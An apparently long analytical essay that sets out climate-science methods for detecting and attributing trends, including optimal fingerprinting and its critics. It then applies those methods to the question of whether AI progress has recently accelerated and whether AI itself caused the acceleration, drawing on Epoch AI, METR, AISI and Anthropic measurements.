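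The separate lines did well partly because of hindsight. A forecaster in June 2024 couldn't have fitted a line to reasoning models, because OpenAI didn't release o1-preview until that September. Epoch AI added this option after seeing how much reasoning models had changed the scores, so later knowledge influenced the choice of curves even though the test excluded later scores from each fit. This is less of a problem for the finding that progress sped up, since generic steepening curves also beat the straight line.

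The label "reasoning" is also imprecise. Over the same few months, companies made heavier use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, and let models use more computing power to answer each question. The pair of lines fits whichever change mattered, so the good fit doesn't identify the cause.

Scores on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and the single straight line fitted them best. One possible reason is that the benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup that recent training hasn't focused on. Another is low statistical power, since Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models.

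The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. A computer can also check whether a reported software flaw is real, but it mostly can't check a plan for a laboratory experiment. The study therefore gives more reason to expect a speed-up in hacking ability than in help with biological weapons.

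### Two models above the UK trend

The same questions apply to AISI's series on cyber tasks, which has even less data. AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI said it was unclear whether they were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend.

Whether a point is surprisingly far above a trend line depends on how well the earlier points determine the line. Suppose seven models, evenly spaced over 15 months, are scattered around an exponential trend with a standard deviation of half a doubling. (AISI's real series differs in its details.) If the line were known exactly, a new model released two and a half months after the last one would fall outside the 95% range if its horizon were more than about twice the predicted value. But seven points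 leave both the height and the slope of the line uncertain, and this uncertainty grows beyond the end of the data. Allowing for it, the new model's horizon would have to be about 3.2 times the predicted value to fall outside the range.

A second model above the fitted line adds less evidence of a change in trend than it seems to. If the trend had not changed and the errors were independent, the chance that two new models would both land above the line would be 25%. But the fitted line may be too low, and that error would affect both models, so the chance in this example is about 32%.

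Large gaps above the trend are better evidence than the fact that two models are above it, and AISI describes both models as substantially above. The size of the gaps is hard to estimate because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview had a perfect record on the six longest tasks. GPT-5.5 always passed five of them, and the sixth too once AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. With so few failures on long tasks, the upper error bars on both models' horizons are very wide. The claim that the models are above the trend is therefore much better supported than any estimate of how far above it they are.

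The token limit makes the models comparable, and without it the success rates were too high for AISI to calculate horizons. The limit may also hide some of the growth. In the simulated company networks, where AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, recent models gained more from extra tokens than older ones did.

Two models released within about three months of the February estimate can't establish the new doubling time, because estimating it requires models released over a longer period. Suppose both had four times the horizon that the 4.7-month trend predicted. If this was a one-off jump, models released six months later would still have about four times the horizon predicted for them. If horizons had instead begun doubling every 2.5 months, those later models would have almost nine times the predicted horizon. To distinguish these cases, AISI needs to test the later models on tasks long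 enough for them to fail.

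## How climate science separates a trend from variability and assigns a cause

Climate scientists have spent decades working on how to detect a change in a trend and how to identify its cause, which detection alone doesn't establish. Their data are limited because they have no second Earth for comparison, and thermometers have covered much of the planet only since the mid-nineteenth century. Temperatures also fluctuate without any outside influence. For example, El Niño, an irregular warming of the tropical Pacific, can raise the global average for a year or so and then fade.

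In 1990, the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) found that observations were not yet enough to attribute "all or even a large part" of the warming to greenhouse gases (quoted in Tandon, 2024, Carbon Brief's *Q&A*). In 2001, it reported that studies "consistently find evidence for an anthropogenic signal" in the previous 35 to 50 years. By then the record was longer, and the statistical methods had also improved.

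### Why the global average is not enough

Early studies tested whether the global average temperature had risen by more than random fluctuation would explain. The philosopher Corey Dethier explains in *Calibrating Statistical Tools* that this method can detect a change but is little help in attributing it to a cause, because different causes have much the same effect on the average. A brighter Sun and extra carbon dioxide would both warm the surface, for example. But a brighter Sun would also warm the stratosphere, while carbon dioxide traps heat lower down and cools the stratosphere. The pattern that a particular cause should leave across places, heights or times is called its *fingerprint*.

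The table gives made-up temperature changes, in degrees Celsius, at three heights over several decades. The troposphere is the lowest layer of the atmosphere, and the stratosphere lies above it.

| | Near the surface | Upper troposphere | Stratosphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed change | +0.8 | +1.1 | −0.8 |
| Simulated effect of greenhouse gases | +0.8 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Simulated effect of the Sun | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
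| Variability (standard deviation) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The surface figure fits perfectly if greenhouse gases had exactly their simulated effect, or if the Sun had four times its simulated effect. But a solar effect that strong would have warmed the stratosphere by 1.6 degrees, and the stratosphere cooled by 0.8 degrees.

### Optimal fingerprinting step by step

Klaus Hasselmann, who later won a Nobel Prize for this work, developed a way to make such comparisons with many noisy measurements at once. Allen and Tett (1999), in *Checking for model consistency in optimal fingerprinting*, treated it as a regression:

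y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + ε

Here y is the list of observed changes, each x is the pattern of changes a climate model produces in response to one cause, and ε is variability. The regression estimates the scaling factors, β. A factor of 1 means the cause had the effect the model simulated, and a factor of 0 means its pattern is absent from the observations.

To judge whether a factor could differ from zero by chance, researchers need to know how much the climate varies by itself. They can't observe that, so they use *control runs*, in which a climate model simulates centuries with greenhouse gases, the Sun and other outside influences held constant. They cut each run into segments as long as the real record. The changes within these segments show how large a trend can arise from variability alone.

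The results go into a covariance matrix, C, which records how much each measurement varies and which ones vary together. This matters because El Niño warms many places at once, so their readings are not independent. The estimate of the scaling factors is

β̂ = (XᵀC⁻¹X)⁻¹XᵀC⁻¹y

where the columns of X are the simulated patterns and ᵀ means that rows and columns change places. This is *generalised least squares*. Multiplying by C⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix, reduces the weight of measurements that are noisy or that largely repeat each other. The method is "optimal" in the sense that, if C is right and the other assumptions of the regression hold, no other unbiased linear estimate has smaller errors. The variance of the estimates is (XᵀC⁻¹X)⁻¹.

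Suppose that variability at the three heights in the table is independent. Each measurement then has a weight of one divided by its variance, which gives 100 for the surface and 25 for each of the others. The first entry of XᵀC⁻¹X is 100 × 0.8² + 25 × 1.0² + 25 × (−1.0)², or 114. Working out the other entries in the same way gives two equations:

114β_G + 11β_S = 111.5

11β_G + 9β_S = 13.5

The estimate is 0.94 for greenhouse gases (95% interval 0.75 to 1.14) and 0.35 for the Sun (−0.35 to 1.04).

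According to *Granger causal inference for climate change attribution* (Risser, Ombadi and Wehner, 2024), a cause is detected if its interval excludes 0, and it passes the further test for attribution if the interval also includes 1. Greenhouse gases pass both tests here. The Sun's interval includes both 0 and 1, so the data can't show whether it contributed nothing or as much as the model simulated. Attribution requires detection first because an estimate can be consistent with 1 simply by being very imprecise.

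Attribution also requires ruling out other explanations. The *residual check* compares what the regression leaves unexplained with the variability in the control runs. It divides each residual by its standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. With both causes in the regression, the total is 0.25, well below the 5% limit of 3.84. With only one cause, the limit rises to 5.99 because the regression estimates one factor fewer. Greenhouse gases alone give a total of 1.2, which is within that limit. The Sun alone gives 90, so it can't explain the observations at any strength.

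This result depends mostly on the stratospheric measurement. Without it, the two simulated patterns are so similar that the estimated greenhouse factor becomes 1.5, with an interval from −0.7 to 3.7. That interval includes zero, so the effect of the gases is no longer detected. Adding thermometers at the surface would help little if both causes had the same pattern there.

Allen and Tett applied their version to weather-balloon temperature records from different heights. They detected the influence of greenhouse gases with high confidence, but the combined influence of sulphate pollution and ozone loss was less clear.

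### Errors in the simulations

Control runs are too short to estimate the covariance matrix C well. For 100 measurements, C has 5,050 distinct entries, and a 1,000-year run contains only 20 separate 50-year segments from which to estimate them. Researchers often use overlapping segments to get more out of the run, but by the rule of thumb in *Estimating signal amplitudes in optimal fingerprinting, part I* (Allen and Stott, 2003), these would be worth only about 30 independent ones.

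Inverting a matrix estimated from so little data can magnify its errors. If a measurement has a true standard deviation of 0.2 but a standard deviation of only 0.05 in the control run, it gets 16 times the weight it should have. Allen and Tett worried about a related error that longer runs would not fix. Climate models tend to show too little variability on small spatial scales, so the regression may rely heavily on details that the models get wrong and detect a cause that isn't there.

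Their remedy was to keep only the large-scale features whose simulated variability passes the residual check. The results can depend on how many features researchers keep, which is a partly arbitrary choice. Later studies often use *regularisation* instead, which blends the estimated matrix with a simple one that treats all measurements as independent and equally noisy. Dethier notes that the blend may describe the real variability less accurately. Researchers use it because its inverse is much more stable, which makes estimates of β more reliable.

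Allen and Stott recommend using one part of the control run to choose the weights and a statistically independent part to calculate the uncertainty. The weights partly fit chance features of the data used to choose them, so variability in those data will look smaller than it would in new data.

The simulated patterns also contain noise, because a model's climate fluctuates as the real one does. Researchers reduce this noise by averaging several runs that start from slightly different conditions. Ignoring the remaining noise makes the upper end of the interval too low and biases β towards zero, which could make the real response look weaker than the simulated one even if the model were perfect.

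Allen and Stott illustrate this with an observed trend of 2 units and an average of 1 unit across four model runs. Variability has a standard deviation of 1 in the observations and in each run, so the average of four runs has a standard deviation of 0.5. The best estimate of the real response is twice the simulated one. If researchers treat the model average as exact, the chance that the true ratio exceeds 4.5 is about 0.6%. Allowing for noise in both numbers raises that chance to about 13%, because the model's true trend could be much closer to zero than 1 unit.

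Allen and Stott's version of the regression corrects for this, but it can't replace the missing information. They suggest that three or four runs may be enough for a strong signal, such as the effect of greenhouse gases on surface temperature, but that a weak signal, such as the Sun's effect, is likely to need more.

### Detection before emergence

A signal *emerges* when it exceeds a stated multiple of the variability, meaning that conditions have moved outside what used to be normal. Rice (2025), in *Emergence vs Detection & Attribution*, gives the threshold as one standard deviation. Detection requires only enough evidence of any change, which a long record can provide while the change is still small.

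Suppose the hottest day of the year at some location varies with a standard deviation of 1°C and has been warming by 0.01°C a year. The warming emerges after 100 years, when it reaches 1°C. If the years are independent, the standard error of a trend fitted to n years is

SE = σ × √(12 / (n(n² − 1)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the yearly values. After 80 years the standard error is 0.0048°C a year. A measured trend of 0.01°C a year would then be 2.07 standard errors from zero, which is significant at the 5% level, although the total warming is only 0.8°C. Real years are often correlated, which delays detection. With a correlation of 0.3 between one year and the next, it would take about 95 years for a measured trend of this size to become significant, still slightly before emergence.

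A change can also emerge before its trend is detected. If the hottest day warmed by 0.04°C a year, the change would reach the one-standard-deviation threshold of 1°C after 25 years. But the measured trend would typically be only 1.4 standard errors from zero, so most 25-year records would not show a significant trend. With this threshold and independent years, detection tends to come first only when the trend takes more than about 46 years to emerge.

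Confusing the two has practical consequences. Rice describes a dispute over a table in the IPCC's 2021 report that shows whether and when a signal has emerged, or will emerge, in various kinds of extreme weather. Some critics of mainstream climate science cite it as evidence that scientists have not detected changes in most extremes, or cannot attribute them to people. Rice connects this argument with a 2025 report from the US Department of Energy.

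The climate scientists Tim Osborn and Andrew Dessler objected that the table is about emergence. Scientists had already detected changes in many of the extremes and, in many cases, attributed them to human influence. Someone planning flood defences may well care more about emergence, since it indicates when unfamiliar conditions become common. But a signal that hasn't emerged may still be real and growing, and its absence from the table is not evidence against a human cause.

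### McKitrick's challenge to the regression

In *The IPCC's attribution methodology is fundamentally flawed*, the economist Ross McKitrick (2021) criticizes the statistics of fingerprinting and calls its results "unreliable and largely meaningless". He mainly disputes Allen and Tett's claim that their regression gives the best unbiased estimates. The estimates are unbiased only if the errors average zero whatever the simulated patterns are. McKitrick argues that Allen and Tett left out this condition and that later fingerprinting studies never tested it.

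The condition fails if researchers leave out a cause whose pattern resembles that of one they include. Suppose an unknown influence had changed the temperatures in the earlier example by +0.2, +0.25 and −0.25 degrees, exactly a quarter of the greenhouse pattern. The regression would attribute these changes to greenhouse gases and raise their factor by 0.25. The residuals would stay the same, so checking them would not reveal the mistake.

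McKitrick is therefore right that passing the check doesn't validate the whole regression. He adds that Allen and Tett never stated precisely which hypothesis the check tests or proved how its result should be distributed. Allen and Stott had already acknowledged part of this in 2003, warning that the distribution used for the check is only approximately valid.

He also considers the method circular. The control runs come from models built on the assumption that greenhouse gases have a large effect, so he argues that researchers can't use them to test whether the gases have no effect. This objection is weaker, because the gases stay constant in a control run and their assumed effect cannot produce a trend there. The assumptions behind that effect can still influence how strongly the simulated climate fluctuates, which is a reason to compare the fluctuations with other evidence.

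A wrong greenhouse pattern is also unlikely to create a false detection. If the gases had no effect, the observations could match the wrong pattern only by chance, and the test allows for chance matches. Allen and Stott make this point and add that a wrong pattern is a much more serious problem for anyone who interprets β as a measure of the real effect's strength. A low β might mean that the gases have little effect or that the regression used the wrong pattern.

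Statisticians who reviewed the criticism concluded that much of it does not invalidate the method if the control run is independent of the observations and gives an estimate of the variability that converges on the true value as the simulated data increase. If that estimate does not converge, the estimates of β are still unbiased under routine assumptions but are no longer the most precise available.

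The error bars can still be wrong in that case. If variability in the example were twice as large as assumed at every height, the greenhouse factor would still be 0.94, but its interval should run from 0.55 to 1.34 rather than from 0.75 to 1.14. The routine assumptions also include that no other cause produces a similar pattern. The regression cannot establish this, so the argument has to rest on knowledge of what else could have warmed the surface and cooled the stratosphere.

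Li, Wang and colleagues later revised the method's treatment of noisy simulated patterns in *Improved Optimal Fingerprinting Based on Estimating Equations Reaffirms Anthropogenic Effect* and, as the title indicates, still found a human influence on global warming.

### What agreement between studies confirms

The simulated variability is hard to check because nobody can measure how the present climate would behave without human influence. Extrapolating from evidence that predates thermometers, such as tree rings, is risky, and warming may itself change how much the climate fluctuates. Some philosophers have suggested that the success of attribution studies that rely on these variability estimates might be indirect evidence that the estimates are right.

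*Stability, Robustness Reasoning, and Measuring the Human Contribution to Warming* (Dethier, 2025) tests this idea on three recent studies that the IPCC compared. The studies estimated and used variability in different ways, yet they put human-caused warming between 1850–1900 and 2010–2019 at 1.03, 1.06 and 1.11°C. The observed warming was 1.06°C. Each study's best estimate falls within the error bars of the other two.

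This agreement would support the variability estimates only if wrong estimates would probably have produced disagreement. *Robust Detection of Forced Warming in the Presence of Potentially Large Climate Variability* (Sippel, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2021) provides evidence that wrong estimates wouldn't have. Current studies typically find that people caused at least about 85% of the warming from 1980 to 2019. Dethier reports that this lower bound stayed near 85% when Sippel's team doubled the main patterns of variability, and also when it used only the models with the most variability. Doing both together lowered it to about 70%.

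In terms of likelihood ratios, suppose the three studies had a 95% chance of agreeing if the variability estimates were accurate and a 90% chance if they were badly wrong. Their agreement would then multiply the odds that the estimates are accurate by only 1.06. If inaccurate estimates had left just a 30% chance of agreement, the odds would have more than tripled. (These probabilities are illustrative.)

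Dethier concludes that the agreement does little to confirm the variability estimates, because even large errors in them would barely change the estimated human contribution. For the same reason, such errors are unlikely to have distorted the attribution results. He finds some further support for these results in estimates of how much the planet warms as carbon dioxide builds up. Two estimates that depend on attribution give 1.8 and 1.84°C for the standard measure of this response, while estimates from theory, the instrumental record and volcanic eruptions give 1.9 to 2.0°C. He regards this evidence as positive but inconclusive, because it isn't clear how much the estimates would have disagreed if the attribution results had been wrong.

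The insensitivity has limits. Results from individual climate models are much less stable than those that combine many models. Dethier notes that single-model analyses often fail the consistency checks or can't distinguish human from natural causes, although none has provided evidence against a human contribution. Sippel and colleagues warn that the observed trend is only about twice the standard deviation of trends in some high-variability models. If those models were right, it would be highly unlikely, but not completely implausible, that natural variability explained a substantial part of the warming.

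A doubling test also covers only some of the possible errors. It shows what happens if natural fluctuations are larger than expected, but not what happens if a neglected outside cause has the same fingerprint as greenhouse gases.

### Attribution without a climate model

Fingerprinting depends on simulated interventions. Researchers change the greenhouse gases in a model, leave everything else alone and record the response. Risser and colleagues call this *Pearl causality*, after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, because it estimates what would have happened without the cause. They contrast it with *Granger causality*, after the economist Clive Granger, in which one variable helps to predict another.

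A basic Granger test fits two regressions to the same series, such as temperature. The first predicts the series from its own past values and those of other relevant variables. The second adds past values of the suspected cause. If the addition improves the fit by more than chance would explain, the suspected cause passes the test.

Risser and colleagues used a related method that they call a *statistical counterfactual*. They regressed observed global temperatures from 1900 to 2015 on three variables: human influence on the planet's energy balance, volcanic particles in the stratosphere, and an El Niño index. They then used the regression to make two temperature predictions, one with human influence at its 2015 level and one with it at its 1900 to 1929 average, holding volcanoes and El Niño at their averages in both. The difference between the predictions is the estimated human contribution.

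The regression explained 86% of the variation in temperature, and the remaining variation had a standard deviation of 0.13°C. The table compares its estimates with the IPCC's ranges, which cover a slightly different period. Aerosols are small airborne particles, many from pollution, and they mostly cool the climate. The IPCC's range in the aerosol row covers all human influences other than greenhouse gases.

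| Cause | Regression estimate (95% interval) | IPCC range |
|---|---|---|
| All human influence | +1.03°C (0.95 to 1.11) | +0.8 to +1.3°C |
| Greenhouse gases | +1.30°C (1.20 to 1.40) | +1.0 to +2.0°C |
| Aerosols | −0.27°C (−0.29 to −0.25) | −0.8 to 0°C |

Risser and colleagues argue that this close agreement shows the regression gets the right answer for the right reason. Their argument is more convincing for the total than for the separate contributions. Greenhouse gases and aerosols changed so closely together that the regression couldn't estimate their effects separately, so the team added them into one variable with one coefficient. The split between them therefore comes entirely from the estimates of how much each changed the energy balance, which the regression treats as exact. This is why all three intervals extend about 7 or 8% on either side of their estimates, and why the aerosol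 interval is so much narrower than the IPCC's.

The regression also can't rule out a hidden cause. World population rose over the same period and would also have helped predict temperature. Physics gives good reasons to prefer greenhouse gases as the explanation, but the regression doesn't. Researchers can use a climate model to raise greenhouse gas levels while holding other influences constant, although the result depends on how accurately the model simulates the climate.

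The choice of additional variables also changes what the regression estimates. Warming might increase heavy rainfall both directly and by altering El Niño. A regression that includes El Niño estimates only the direct effect, so it would understate the total effect if warming also acted through El Niño. Omitting El Niño would avoid that problem but leave its natural swings in the rainfall record as noise.

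The observational approach is fast, takes little computing, and avoids errors in simulated temperature or rainfall. Risser and colleagues favour combining it with climate models. Their earlier work examined rainfall in the contiguous United States, where the signal is weak and models simulate local rain poorly. They first used model experiments to decide which causes to include. The experiments suggested that greenhouse gases and aerosols were essential, while changes in land use, ozone, volcanoes and the Sun could safely be left out.

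Risser and colleagues then fitted the resulting formula to about a century of rain-gauge records and attributed seasonal changes in average and extreme rainfall to human influence. They used the model experiments to justify the choice of variables and the gauge records to estimate the size of the effects. They caution that the formula may not hold in other regions or in a much warmer climate.

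## Testing AI progress for a signal and a cause

Anthropic's safety rules include a threshold for when AI doubles the pace of AI research, so that two years of progress take one. Showing that this has happened would require detecting a sustained doubling in a short series of model scores, then attributing it to AI rather than to more computing power or better ideas from people.

Climate scientists use fingerprinting to test for both a signal and its cause. The method requires them to know how much the record varies by itself, and that variation must not change over time. Each cause needs a predicted pattern, the effects of different causes must add together, and separate measures must not share errors. AI records don't fully meet any of these conditions. Researchers have tested AI progress for bends and debated their causes, but published work doesn't appear to use fingerprinting, so the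 comparisons with climate science and the worked examples below are new reasoning.

### How many models it takes to detect a speed-up

Suppose a capability index has been rising by 15 points a year, and a record-setting model comes out every two months. Each score differs from the underlying trend by a random error with a standard deviation, σ, of 2 points. For n records spaced Δ years apart, the standard error formula used for yearly temperatures becomes

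SE = σ / (Δ√(n(n² − 1)/12))

With four records, the standard error of the estimated rate is 2/(1/6 × √5), or 5.4 points a year. If the rate has doubled from 15 to 30 points a year, the increase is 2.8 standard errors. With three records, it would be only 1.8. If the rate has risen only to 20, seven records, spanning a year, are needed for the increase to exceed two standard errors.

These counts are optimistic because the measured slope will often be lower than the true one. Four records would show a doubling at the two-standard-error level 79% of the time, but seven records would show a rise to 20 only 58% of the time. The counts also assume that the old trend is known exactly and that the errors are independent. The table shows how many records are needed to detect a change when one of these assumptions fails.

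| New rate (points a year) | Old trend known, errors independent | Old trend estimated from 7 records | Errors accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 25 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 20 | 7 | 12 | 25 |

Errors accumulate when a lucky gain in one model carries over to its successors, as it might if a company happens to find a good training method and keeps using it. The best estimate of the rate then depends only on the first and last scores, and its standard error is σ/(Δ√(n − 1)). This standard error falls much more slowly as records are added than it would with independent errors, so detecting a rise to 20 takes 25 records, or four years. Correlation that fades quickly has less effect. If each error had a correlation of 0.5 with the next, detecting a rise to 20 would take eight records instead of seven.

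If σ really is 2 points, a doubling is therefore detectable within months even under poor conditions, but a smaller acceleration could continue for years without anyone being able to confirm it.

The change also emerges before it can be detected, whereas slow climate trends are often detected first. After the rate doubles, the underlying trend takes less than two months to rise 2 points (one standard deviation) above the old line, but detecting the change takes six. A new model can therefore be well above the old trend while there is still little evidence about the new rate.

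### Past errors in place of a control run

An AI company has no control run, because nobody can simulate how its scores would have fluctuated without AI assistance. The obvious substitute is the scatter of past scores around the old trend line.

This scatter gives only a rough estimate of σ. If eight models lie around a straight line with an estimated σ of 2 points, the 95% interval for the true value runs from about 1.3 to 4.4. Detecting a rise to 20 could then take from 5 to 12 records. Past scores also differ from a control run because researchers may already have been using AI when they built those models. If AI was speeding up progress by then, the baseline would include some of its effect.

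In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a procedure closer to a control run. It recalculated its index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out. This resembles cutting a control run into segments and looking for false alarms. But there are only a few releases to check, and they are not independent. Even with eight independent releases and no false alarms, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 31%.

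Each score also has its own error, which comes from the choice of benchmarks. Anthropic calculated its error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. These refits share most of their data, so their scores vary less than scores from fresh sets of benchmarks would. For a simple average, the spread of the refits would be only half the true standard error. Anthropic does not mention a correction for this, so its error bars may be too narrow.

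The errors also change over time, which violates the assumption of stable statistics. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy to separate Mythos Preview from a slightly stronger or weaker model, so its score is less certain than those of earlier models. A regression can give uncertain scores less weight, just as generalised least squares does with noisy thermometers. This accounts for differences in the size of the errors, but not for new benchmarks changing what the index measures. One safeguard is to recalculate the trend using only benchmarks that cover models from both before and after the suspected break.

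### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic's version of the ECI, the AECI, combines Epoch AI's public data with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Anthropic fits two lines to its record-setting models, as Epoch AI did, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. For Mythos Preview, it tried a breakpoint at each of the three previous models. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, lists the slopes.

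| Breakpoint | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The ratio of 4.3 is the least reliable of the three. Only Mythos Preview came after Opus 4.6, by about two months, so its score alone determines the later slope. A 2-point error in that score would change the slope by 12 points a year. A model exactly on the old trend that scored 2 points too high by chance would have produced a ratio of about 1.8 at this breakpoint. All three ratios also depend on the same unusual model, Mythos Preview, so they are not independent tests.

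Anthropic acknowledged that it had few data points and that using other reasonable benchmarks could raise or lower the score. It concluded that its trajectory had bent upward but didn't know whether the change would last. In its next card, for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic placed that model about 1 point above the old trend, within the error bars, and Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the trend. The slope ratio excludes Opus 4.7 because it did not set a record.

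Leaving out Opus 4.7 loses evidence about what caused the jump. If better research methods were the cause, some of the benefit might have reached Opus 4.7 too. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use, which suggests it is a much larger model. He considers the two most plausible explanations to be an unusually large increase in training compute and chance. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* adds that Anthropic may have optimised more heavily for its internal benchmarks, and that the rate of progress could fall again once Anthropic's compute returns to trend.

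### Whether two indices confirm each other

The ECI and METR's time horizons both appear to speed up in 2024. If their errors were independent, this agreement would be strong evidence of a real acceleration. Suppose each index has an 80% chance of showing a speedup when progress has accelerated and a 20% chance when it hasn't. With independent errors, speedups in both would multiply the odds of a real acceleration by 16. But suppose the errors are correlated, so that when one index shows a speedup, the other also does 90% of the time if progress has accelerated and 70% of the time if it hasn't. Speedups in both would then multiply the odds by only about 5, compared with 4 for a single index.

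There is good reason to expect the two indices to share errors, and critics have identified a plausible one. METR's suite combines very short software tasks with a separate set of longer ones. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady progress will look faster once models reach them. Many of the benchmarks added to the ECI from 2024 onwards tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which the new reasoning models were best at. These benchmarks also seem to separate models more sharply than older ones do. Both indices could therefore start rising faster at about the same time because both had moved to a different kind of test.

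WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, which is consistent with this explanation because it has no join between old and new tests, but equally consistent with Epoch AI's explanations. Two more direct checks would be to fit trends separately within each set of METR's tasks and to recalculate the ECI without benchmarks released after the suspected bend. The second check would stop working once models neared full marks on the remaining benchmarks.

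Another problem is that capability has no natural unit like the degree, which has the same physical meaning at 10°C as at 20°C. The ECI's points depend on its assumed S-shaped curve, and other curves could fit the data about as well while stretching some parts of the scale. Steady doubling in METR's horizon looks explosive when plotted in hours but forms a straight line when plotted in doublings. In hours, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than all previous progress combined.

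This objection is strong against claims of gradual acceleration, because stretching the upper part of a scale can turn steady progress into accelerating progress. It is weaker against claims of a sudden break. If the rate doubles overnight, then on any smoothly stretched version of the scale, the slope just after the break is twice the slope just before it. Only an abrupt change in the scale itself, such as the join between two sets of tests, can create or hide such a break. But a dozen noisy scores rarely show whether a change was sudden, so the choice of scale still matters.

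Two indices can also seem to contradict each other without providing independent evidence. Todd reports that Mythos Preview looked like about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index, while outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI had not published a score for it. The outside estimate came from converting Anthropic's score to Epoch AI's scale, which Naam says he did with the help of Claude Opus. This conversion tests how the two scales relate, not whether new benchmarks would give the same result.

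### Anthropic's case against an AI cause

Anthropic concluded that the bend up to Mythos Preview did not reflect a doubling caused by AI. Its most direct evidence came from interviews with the people behind the main advances, who said AI had not helped them significantly. Anthropic could not publish the details. Such interviews can show who had the important ideas, but AI could still have sped up the work by running more experiments or fixing code faster. The relevant question is how much longer the same people would have taken to get the same results without AI.

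Anthropic also followed up on early reports that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. The contributions were real but smaller than people first thought, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. That is evidence against autonomous discovery, but a model that only follows instructions can still make research much faster.

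It also argues that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the work that went into building that model, so any AI contribution came from earlier models. This is a good reason not to use the slope to judge what Mythos Preview can do, but it is not evidence about what caused the bend.

The remaining argument starts from a survey in which technical staff estimated how much more productive Mythos Preview made them than having no AI at all. The geometric mean was about 4×. Anthropic calculated that this would speed up overall progress by less than 2×, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress would require roughly ten times the uplift staff had reported.

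This calculation depends mostly on the *elasticity*, the exponent a. If computing power is fixed and progress is proportional to labour^a, an uplift of u multiplies progress by u^a. If a doubling takes an uplift of 40×, a is ln 2/ln 40, or about 0.19. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With an exponent of 0.55, an uplift of 3.5× is enough for a doubling.

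| Productivity uplift | Where the figure comes from | Progress if a = 0.19 | Progress if a = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | Greenblatt's estimate for Mythos Preview | 1.1× | 1.3× |
| 4× | Anthropic's staff survey on Mythos Preview | 1.3× | 2.1× |
| 12× | Later staff reports on an unreleased model | 1.6× | 3.9× |

With the survey figure of 4×, the threshold is either far off or already crossed, depending on which exponent is used. The exponent is hard to estimate because labour and compute tend to grow together, as greenhouse gases and aerosols did in the temperature record. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that some estimates of software progress could change almost tenfold if researchers relaxed doubtful statistical assumptions.

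The survey figure is also uncertain. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt considers it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast. Todd reports Greenblatt's estimate as 1.6× and notes that software engineers in an earlier METR study greatly overestimated how much AI had helped them. METR (2026) found that the survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the survey's size and framing.

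Records of code output offer a partial check. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, calculates from this that coding agents made researchers more than twice as productive. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, so the true figure is lower if AI writes longer programs for the same job.

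### From "no doubling" to "about double"

Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, stated that Anthropic's internal measures did "not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" and that external testing was consistent with this.

Six weeks later, METR published the findings of its investigation inside the company. According to Zvi, who quotes them at length, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, but said other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

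The two conclusions differ less than they seem to. Zvi reports that the Opus 5.5 card had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5×, and METR's series includes unreleased models that finished training as late as October. "Sustained" also has no stated duration. Four records over six months would usually be enough to detect a doubling, given the error assumed earlier, but someone could reasonably want a year of records before calling it sustained.

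METR's 95% interval for the slope ratio on the AECI runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Because the interval excludes 1, METR has detected an acceleration, subject to the problems with the index, but the scores can't establish whether the rate has at least doubled, since the interval includes 2. METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3× or 3×, both of which fall outside the interval. The interval doesn't account for uncertainty about whether the index measures the right thing.

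The threshold also requires the doubling to be due to AI. According to Tadepalli, METR estimates that AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up. If the effects of the different causes multiply and the share is measured on a logarithmic scale, AI's contribution to a 1.9-fold speed-up is 1.9^0.8, or about 1.7×. Applying the same share to the ends of METR's interval gives 1.4 to 2.3, which still includes 2.

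Tadepalli argues that AI's share is below 50% after accounting for growth in R&D compute, the computing power used for experiments. With a share of 50%, the interval runs from 1.2 to 1.7 and excludes a doubling. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Tadepalli's argument concerns R&D compute.

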